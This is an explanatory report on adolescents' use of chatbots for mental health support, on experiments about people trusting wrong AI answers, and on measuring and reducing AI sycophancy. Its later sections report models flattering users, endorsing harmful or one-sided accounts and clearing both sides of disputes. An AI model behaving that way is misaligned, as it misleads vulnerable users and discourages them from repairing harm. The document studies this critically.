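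Some conversations counted in surveys are so minor that few parents would expect to hear about them. The question in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covered advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed". That would include a 15-year-old in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?"

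Users who don't mention the chatbot can come to harm even when others know about their problem. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient has been taking advice from AI can't correct it if it is wrong, which is one reason clinicians have recently been advised to ask. McBain and colleagues also acknowledge a benefit, writing that such advice "may circumvent stigma associated with disclosure to adults or peers" (quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, 2026). They did not measure how many users had told nobody about the problem, which one would need to know to weigh that benefit against the risk.

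### Why an English study found so few users

In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), 2.7% of 24,132 students at English secondary schools and colleges said they had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Other surveys of young people have found much higher rates. Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* puts the share at one in four among nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales, and Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports the same proportion from a University of Bath study. In a survey of 5,500 American schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help in distress.

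| Survey | Ages | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues, England | Mostly 11–18 | February–May 2025 | Mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| RAND's earlier survey, US | 12–21 | February–March 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, US | 12–21 | November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
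| Youth Endowment Fund, England and Wales | 13–17 | Not stated | Mental health support | 25% |
| JED Foundation (OPB), US | 9–17 | Reported October 2026 | Schoolwork, plus company or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

The surveys' dates explain part of the gap between England and America, because chatbot use was growing quickly. But RAND's earlier survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, took place at the same time as the English one and still found 13.1%, almost five times the English figure. The rise to 19.2% may partly reflect changes in method, because the researchers added "stressed" to the question between the two surveys and recruited people from a different panel.

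Age explains more of the difference. The English students were 14 on average, while half of McBain's sample was 17 or older, and the odds of use were 3.65 times as high among Americans aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14. But even comparing the oldest Americans with the youngest would not produce a fivefold difference. Nationality can't be the explanation either, given the Youth Endowment Fund's result.

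This leaves question wording as probably the largest cause. Okechukwu and colleagues asked where students had found mental health support, and listed AI beside friends, websites and specialist services. They note that many other researchers start by asking how people use AI, which may prompt more people to remember a conversation about feelings. The boy with the chemistry test might well say yes to RAND's question and no to Okechukwu's. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, cites a review in which published estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, largely because researchers define the activity differently.

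### Whether AI adds to other help or replaces it

Of the English students who used AI, 92.1% had also gone to another source of support in the same year, and 46.1% had used health or social care services. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other help for most students. Even so, 63.2% of users wanted more support than they were getting. Okechukwu told Dolan she found this combination surprising.

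The conclusion is reasonable for the students the survey counted, but the wording that kept the number of users low may also have raised the share with other help. Students who think of a chatbot as "mental health support" may be more likely to have already sought support elsewhere. If other surveys are more accurate, many more students confide in chatbots without calling it that, and nobody knows how many of them have told a person. Students could also have told a friend about one problem, such as bullying, and only the chatbot about another, such as self-harm. And a girl who spoke to her mother in September may have stopped by March because the chatbot was easier, but the survey would record both sources without showing that one had replaced the other.

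KFF found that 58% of American adults who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health later saw a mental health professional. The others may not have needed one. Adults under 30 seem about as likely as users of all ages to follow up on mental health questions. About 28% of them had asked AI about their mental health and 16% had asked without following up, so roughly 43% of those who asked did follow up.

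The English students who turned to AI were more vulnerable than their classmates. The odds of turning to AI were more than three times as high for Asian students as for White students, and more than twice as high for trans and gender-diverse students as for their classmates. The odds were also higher among students who often lacked food, often felt lonely or had ever harmed themselves. Some of these students may have had more reason to fear a bad reaction from a person, but the researchers did not ask why they chose AI. Among adults, Amat-Lefort and colleagues found the opposite pattern for social standing, perhaps because they counted so much everyday use as support.

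In the JED survey, too, young people who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, said it was unclear whether AI use contributed to the distress or whether distressed students were turning to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who was not involved in the survey, thought both might be happening.

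Only 52 of the English students had used AI and nothing else, or about two in a school of 1,000. Nearly 8,000 students who began the questionnaire stopped before reaching the question, so there may have been others. The researchers had promised anonymity to encourage honest answers, and collected no names, so they could not tell any school who these pupils were.

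## Experiments on whether people check AI answers

No published experiment seems to have varied how embarrassed people felt and then measured how carefully they checked an AI's answers. The idea that feeling unjudged makes people less critical therefore rests on indirect evidence. Researchers have shown that people often accept wrong answers from AI, and may do so more often when the AI is friendly. But most of the questions in these studies were about subjects such as forests, films and physics, which few people are ashamed to ask about.

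### The missing experiment

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies often treat as one. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong, *verification* is checking it against another source, and *reliance* is letting it affect a decision. The man with the gambling debts might doubt what a chatbot tells him about a loan and still sign for it because he wants to be done with it all. Or he might look up the interest rate and misread it.

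Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measured reliance, but few measured the other two directly. None compared how people treat answers on different kinds of subject, such as shameful and ordinary ones. The review focuses on chatbots that organisations provide, so it could have missed studies of other chatbots.

The experiments on embarrassing debts and purchases do not seem to test whether people check AI answers. Neither MIT Sloan nor Roddel mentions giving people a wrong answer to see whether they would notice.

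### Some people always check and some never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did when checking was easy. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

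Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some of the questions. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

Participants described themselves as more selective than this. In written comments, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have checked answers against other AI tools or their own knowledge, but the mismatch is a reason to be wary of surveys about checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of respondents said they always verified AI output. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 said so.

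Checking did not reliably lead to the right answer either. Yazan and his colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of ordinary websites people visited, perhaps because they had chosen questions on which websites disagree. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall. But they did no better on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual, so the difference may come from the people rather than the tools.

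The researchers also measured *chatbot literacy* by asking how well people understood seven terms, including "hallucination" and "token". People with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though they were no more likely to check its answers. Perhaps they were better at judging what they read.

Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the tracking extension. People who wanted to keep something private were probably among the most likely to quit.

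### A warm chatbot and a neutral one

Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one presented the same facts with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to keep exploring the topic. This was the closest the experiment came to making people feel unjudged, but a tool such as a search bar can be free of judgment without being warm.

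People agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one when it was wrong (*p* = .030, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time). The researchers report the difference as 0.72 on a logarithmic scale of odds, on which the neutral chatbot's starting value is −0.60. Converting these values to probabilities gives a rough idea of the size:

neutral: 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.60) ≈ 35%

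warm: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.12) ≈ 53%

These figures are for a participant who is average on the other measures and whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong.

That would be a large effect, but there are reasons for caution. It came from one of many statistical tests, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers combined right and wrong answers. Warmth did not make people check less or significantly lower their accuracy. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Participants also found the neutral chatbot somewhat warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

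Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports a contrary finding, that users may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. If warmth matters, Yazan's results suggest it affects which answer people settle on, not whether they look elsewhere.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who admit they don't know something have a reason to find out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit it. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so nobody could defend following it as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer.

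In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful, by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows one experiment's results per 100 questions, with the number of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

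| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI, no money | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, money | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI, money | 8 | 16 | 76 |

Across the three experiments, people without money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it. Some people using AI must therefore have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

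People were also much more confident with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Refusals to answer, which presumably came with low confidence, can explain only a small part of this difference. They made up 17% of responses in the group without AI, and even if all of them were rated zero, the other responses would have averaged only about 36 (29.6 ÷ 0.83).

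Money made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, so part of the problem was that they were unwilling to think, not that they were unable to. A man deciding whether to borrow £9,000 has far more at stake than 10 cents and may take more care. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test larger sums or record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere. They also did not give another group the same wrong answers from a person or a book, so people might be just as reluctant to say "I don't know" after reading an answer from any source.

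Wrong answers from AI are also hard to spot. *When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people followed an AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

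### Trust in machines and in people

If not being judged made people credulous, they might trust machines more than they trust other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared how people respond to each. The machines included chatbots, virtual characters and robots, and each performed its task about as well as the human it was compared with.

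On average, people trusted machines and humans about equally. The evidence was strong for trust measured by behaviour, such as taking a risk on a partner, but ambiguous for self-reported trust. People showed less *moral engagement* with machines, meaning they were less inclined to act morally towards them and felt less guilt. This fits the finding that people justify themselves less to an AI, but people who feel no guilt towards a chatbot may still read its answers carefully.

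The averages cover studies published from 2003 to 2024, many of them about older systems. More recent experiments with a chatbot that argues its case had more mixed results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an adviser. In one experiment, a chatbot argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. On the last question, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure about. The table shows how often people gave in.

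| Chatbot's first four answers | Participants learned the right answer each time | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

People became wary of a chatbot that gave bad advice only if the researchers told them it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. Secrecy may therefore do harm by keeping people from getting feedback, even if embarrassment has no effect on how critically they read. A gambler's sister, for example, can tell him that last month's advice was wrong only if she knows he took it.

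In another experiment, the adviser was either a chatbot or another participant. On the last question, people accepted wrong claims 63% of the time from the chatbot and 33% of the time from a person. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the chatbot guessed correctly. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long as a person's and used mathematics more often, so better-developed arguments could explain its success. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people accepted its claims because they didn't feel judged.

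### Anxious, young and less educated users

Researchers have not established whether vulnerable users check AI answers less than other people do. The evidence on anxious people is about trust. In interviews for *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025), people with severe social anxiety put the most weight on emotional trust, which they developed through supportive conversations where they did not fear judgment. They might rely on this trust instead of checking answers, since it does not depend on whether the advice is right, but the interviews did not test this.

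*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, found that some users relied on the AI to interpret their relationships and feelings. Sadness and loss of confidence often appeared alongside this deference. Unhappy people may defer more, or deference may make them unhappy. Users also can't look up the answer to questions such as "Does that make me a bad person?"

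People who want a listener who doesn't judge them can still be critical of it. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, some participants valued an affirming chatbot, often because they had few people to support them. Others complained that chatbots were too agreeable. Two participants described chatbots as an affirming outlet for their frustrations, but one also called them "pandering" and the other said they tended to act as a "yes man".

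There is even less evidence on age and education. Yazan's participants were aged 19 to 78 and about two-thirds had a degree, but the main analysis included neither age nor education. Older participants scored slightly lower on chatbot literacy, which doesn't support the idea that young adults are especially easy to mislead. None of these experiments included children.

Jones's team found that people who rated themselves more expert in a subject got more answers right at first but were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy effortful thinking did resist a little better. A well-educated person who is tired and upset at one in the morning may therefore be less protected than his education suggests.

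### The same wrong dose, with and without a friend

Suppose a man stopped taking his blood pressure tablets months ago and is ashamed to tell his doctor. He finds an old box of 100 mg labetalol tablets and asks a chatbot what dose to take. It tells him to start with 500 mg twice a day, the wrong answer that participants saw in *When Should I Trust This?*. The right answer in that experiment was 100 mg twice a day. Both answers ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional.

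If he keeps the answer to himself, he will take ten tablets a day instead of two unless he checks the dose or it seems odd to him. He also lacks one common reason to check, because he isn't sharing the answer with anyone. In the survey of 1,000 AI users, 52.2% said they double-checked AI answers for accuracy before sharing them.

Now suppose he mentions the answer to a friend who has no medical training.

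| What is wrong | Could the friend catch it? |
|---|---|
| The dose is five times too high | Probably not from memory. She could if she read the leaflet or persuaded him to ring a pharmacist, and "ten tablets a day" might make her do so |
| He did not tell the chatbot that he had stopped taking the tablets | Yes, if she knows that he stopped |
| He did not mention another medicine he takes | Only if she knows about it and realises that it matters |
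| He asked how much to take, when he should first have asked whether it was safe to start again alone | Yes. She needs no medical knowledge to ask why he hasn't spoken to his doctor |
| She asks the same chatbot, and it repeats the wrong dose | No. The second answer would make the first look more reliable |

The friend is therefore better at noticing what he left out than at correcting a plausible number. She could also be wrong. If the chatbot had given the right dose, she might have told him to double it because she remembered her father taking more of some other tablet.

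He may not be able to tell which of these friends he has. On the last question in Jones's experiment, human advisers arguing for their own original answer persuaded people 56% of the time when it was right and 43% when it was wrong, a difference that chance could explain. The advisers were strangers discussing reasoning puzzles, and nobody heard a chatbot and a person disagree, so the experiment doesn't show whom he would believe if his friend objected.

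How much she can catch also depends on how much he tells her. The shame that sent him to the chatbot may lead him to say only that he is "back on the tablets", and then she would have no reason to ask about the dose.

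## Experiments on agreeable answers

Chatbots approve of users' actions more readily than people do. In experiments, this approval made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. The participants discussed everyday quarrels, though, so the effect on someone with a shameful secret still has to be inferred.

### Approval and the absence of blame

A listener can avoid condemning someone without approving of everything he did. Suppose the man with the gambling debts types, "I've hidden £9,000 of losses from my wife because I didn't want to worry her. Was that wrong?" One reply is, "You were protecting her from stress, which shows how much you care." Another is, "I can see why you dreaded telling her. But the debt affects her too, and she should hear about it from you, soon." He could read either reply without feeling despised, but only the first implies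 that hiding the debt was fine.

The first reply is an example of *social sycophancy*, which *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as excessive preservation of the user's face, Goffman's term for the image a person claims for himself. A chatbot can preserve it by praising the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge him. It can even flatter him while contradicting him. If he types "I think I did something wrong", the chatbot can approve of his conduct by answering that he did what was right for him.

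Users often fail to notice when a model is flattering them. In one test, a user asked whether they were wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they were not. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Researchers at Stanford suggest that people miss the flattery because models rarely call the user "right" and tend to use neutral, academic language instead.

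### How ELEPHANT measures it

ELEPHANT is a benchmark, or standard test, for four behaviours. To test for the first three in the table, the researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with people's answers to the same requests. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | What it means | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
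| Validation | Reassuring the user that their feelings or views are reasonable | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear advice | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them | 88% | 60% |
| Moral sycophancy | Telling each side of the same dispute that they are not at fault | 48% | Not measured |

A model's score is its percentage minus the human percentage, so the average score for validation is 50 points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose posts where readers had blamed the writer. On average, the models still scored 46 points higher than the top-voted human comments on the same three behaviours.

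To measure moral sycophancy, the researchers took 1,591 disputes in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. Models could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of disputes. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. The gambler's wife might get the same approval for her side as he gets for his.

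Some of the 48% may be leniency. If a model's unbiased judgment was that neither person was at fault, it would clear both, and the test would count this as sycophancy. GPT-4o may also have made the wrongdoers sound more reasonable when it retold their stories.

The comparison with people has a different weakness, since strangers on Reddit can be harsh. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the top-voted comments to show more understanding of the poster's view while still blaming the poster. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. Measures of validation and indirectness therefore penalise some ordinary tact. The second reply to the gambler, for example, might lose marks for "I can see why you dreaded telling her."

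GPT-4o may also judge replies more strictly than people do. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) checked its judgments on 100 newer replies. GPT-4o classified 53% of them as accepting the user's framing, while two human raters classified 31% and 36% that way. The original study found much closer agreement between GPT-4o and its human raters.

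### Where the approval comes from

Many developers train models on people's preferences. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which one people prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like it. If people prefer flattering answers, the model learns to flatter.

In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the preferred answers in training data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Across three collections of advice questions, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. Framing did not differ significantly. The training data therefore do reward some sycophancy, but only slightly.

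In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict general text, then learns to imitate example answers, and then goes through preference training. The table shows the average of four ELEPHANT measures.

| Model | After general text | After example answers | After preference training |
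|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came when the models learned from example answers, which developers select. Preference training raised it in only one of the three models. Part of the increase may reflect learning to write like a helpful assistant, since a model trained only on general text converses poorly. The models are also small, and commercial developers may use preference training more heavily. Still, the results suggest that changing how people rate answers would not be enough to remove sycophancy.

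### What approval does to people in a dispute

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, March 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On general advice questions, the models' rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. Models also approved in 51% of Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the poster, and in 47% of cases where a user described something harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

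In the headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is probably a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results and a relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit disputes, where the human rate was zero. The rate was zero because the sample included only posts whose readers had blamed the writer.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, wrote a message to the other person, and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to put things right. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The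 second, with 801, varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

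| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trusted the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgment were much smaller when the dispute was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. Judging by the team's reported percentage changes, people discussing a real dispute rated themselves about 5.2 for being in the right after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. Their willingness to repair the relationship was about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after disapproval.

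The messages to the other person are closer to actual behaviour than the ratings. Of the people who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approving replies. This may be because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Someone who turns to a chatbot because of the machine heuristic may therefore be especially susceptible to its approval.

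### Limits and the exchange in Science

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so they could not measure how much of the gap came from approval making people less willing to apologise and how much came from disapproval making them more willing. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

Nobody knew who was at fault in the real disputes, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. Participants reported their intentions straight after a single conversation, and the team did not check whether they later apologised or came to depend on a chatbot. The court cases about delusions, by contrast, involve people who talked to chatbots for much longer.

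In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng questioned the experiments' method and interpretation but accepted that they showed the AI's replies affected people's intentions. The researchers answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. The team had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute for the comparison because many users expect AI to be neutral. Ratings from paid online workers gave similar results.

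The experiments left open whether close friends or relatives would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. For the gambler, this question matters more than the Reddit comparison, because the chatbot may be replacing talks with his sister. She might flatter him out of loyalty, but she also has to see his wife at Christmas, which gives her a reason to consider both sides.

### Approval for an ashamed user

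Suppose the gambler tells the chatbot that he hid the debt to spare his wife worry, but leaves out that she asked him twice about money and he lied both times. The chatbot replies that he was being kind. He feels better, decides to say nothing for now, and doesn't mention the conversation to anyone who knows what she asked him.

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence and found that people are more inclined to take an embarrassing problem to a machine, that chatbots often approve of what users have done, and that approval makes people less willing to make amends. Nobody seems to have tested whether ashamed people give a more one-sided account to a chatbot than they would to a relative. So's finding that people justify themselves less to an AI does not settle this, because people can omit damaging facts without making excuses.

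Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports an automated check of about 38,000 conversations in which users wanted advice on what to do. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back on Claude's answers (18% compared with 9%).

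Another Claude model graded the conversations, so the check may have missed some flattery. Only 22% of users mentioned having sought help elsewhere, but the others might have done so without mentioning it. As Anthropic acknowledges, transcripts can't show whom users would have asked instead.

Confiding in a chatbot may affect how it responds. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, created simulated users with different emotional vulnerabilities, including shame, and had them talk to four models. A model's tendency to accept or challenge the user's framing depended on how much the user had confided earlier, even when the latest message was equally personal. Most of the differences the team detected persisted after the user had returned to small talk for several turns. A single-message test could therefore misjudge how a chatbot treats someone who has been confiding in it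 for an hour.

The final step, in which approval keeps the gambler silent, is also untested in people who feel ashamed. In an early version of the Science paper, Cheng and colleagues say they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. Someone who argued with a flatmate may half believe he was right, whereas the gambler may already think he is worthless. Approval could persuade him that he has nothing to confess, or it could relieve his shame enough for him to talk to his wife.

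### Fixes and how newer models score

Users can try to get less agreeable answers by describing their problem as someone else's. The gambler could ask about "a man who has hidden a debt from his wife". In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues rewrote prompts this way and tested them on GPT-4o. For the disputes in which readers had blamed the writer, the model's validation score fell from 76 to 32 points above the human rate, and its indirectness score fell from 87 to 43. Its framing score rose slightly, from 34 to 41, and it still cleared both sides in 35% of disputes, down from 40%.

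Further training had similarly uneven effects. The team trained a small Llama model to prefer less validating answers when people had not validated the user. On the same kind of dispute, its validation score fell from 58 points above the human rate to 3 points below it. But training it to question the user's framing did not work. Telling models to validate less "when it is appropriate" tended to remove nearly all validation or hardly any.

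Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship problems in which users pushed back or gave one-sided accounts. For a demanding test, it had models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice about half as often as Opus 4.6. But much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for the whole reduction.

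Tests of models from 2026 differ widely on how much sycophancy remains. Isley and colleagues described the same disputes in the first and third person to see whether models were more lenient when the wrongdoer was the user. On their scale, 0.5 means no difference and higher values mean more leniency towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they would presumably give the gambler much the same verdict whether he wrote "I" or "a man".

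Changing "I" to "a man" does not protect a user from his own omissions, because the facts remain one-sided. In ELEPHANT's test for moral sycophancy, the other person tells the story instead. Klem and Peters ran this test on four models in spring 2026, through both the public apps and the programming interface that researchers usually use. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides of wrongdoing.

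| Model | Public app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |

Users of three of the four apps would encounter much more sycophancy than most research suggests. The companies may give their apps extra instructions to be warm, but the study could not identify the cause.

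Flattery also builds up during a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to press eight models over five messages each. They scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which they defined as ignoring or distorting the user's feelings, or overriding the user's choices. With ordinary instructions, the share of conversations with some sycophancy ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Almost all the failures (94%) came after the first reply. The team chose difficult scenarios, so everyday rates are probably lower.

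They then changed the instructions. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

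The last set of instructions removed much of the sycophancy without making the models colder. But the team had tuned it to do well on this test, so it might do less well elsewhere.

### Whether a franker chatbot would drive ashamed users away

Many ashamed users choose a chatbot because they expect no judgment, so they might avoid a franker one. Some evidence suggests that tactlessness puts people off more than disagreement does. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies to Reddit posts. Both replies blamed the poster, but one was a more tactful version of the other. Participants rated which writer they would rather approach with a personal problem, on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the tactful version).

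Participants' preference for the tactful versions of human comments averaged +0.99. It was slightly higher, at +1.09, among those who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so people were not just avoiding a verdict they disliked. The preference was only +0.20 for model-written replies, probably because most were already tactful. But participants were reading about other people's misdeeds and were never offered an approving reply.

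In the Science experiments, approval made people more willing to return. In the live conversations, the reported increase of 0.61 points, or 13%, implies average ratings of about 5.3 after approval and 4.7 after disapproval, so even the disapproving chatbot scored above the middle of the scale. An ashamed person might react more strongly than someone discussing a quarrel with a flatmate, and a cold reply to a first confession could make that person end the conversation.

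Developers may be able to avoid that by having a model reach its judgment before adjusting its tone. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more understanding, its leniency score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means it began to side with the user. When they had it answer first and then reword the answer without changing the judgment, the score was 0.48 and the reply was still much more tactful. This method would keep the disagreement that Perry values.

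Some users may leave a chatbot that disagrees with them, however tactful it is. Suppose an agreeable chatbot keeps 100 people like the gambler, and 10 of them eventually tell their partners. A franker one loses 20, but 24 of the remaining 80 tell their partners. By that count the franker chatbot does more good, unless the 20 who left were the most ashamed and had nobody else to ask. Those 20 might also move to a more agreeable chatbot, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason not to be the first to offer a frank one.

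## Records of real use and court cases

The best evidence that a chatbot can lead people to human help comes from English mental health services, where referrals rose after clinics put one on their websites. Records from companion apps are more worrying because they show people confiding serious distress to a program that isn't connected to a clinic, and a minority coming to depend on it. But most of these records come from small groups of volunteers, and they can't show whether the chatbot caused the users' troubles.

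### A chatbot that refers people to therapy

NHS Talking Therapies treats anxiety and depression in England, and people can refer themselves without seeing a doctor. Some services let them do this on their websites through Limbic Access, an AI chatbot that asks about their symptoms and passes the answers to the clinic. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* describes how Habicht and colleagues tested it in 2024, using the records of about 129,400 patients. They compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar ones that used an ordinary online form, and counted referrals for three months before and after the launch.

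| Referrals | Services with the chatbot | Services with a form |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 30,690 | 30,425 |
| Three months after | 36,070 | 32,240 |
| Increase | 17.5% | 6.0% |

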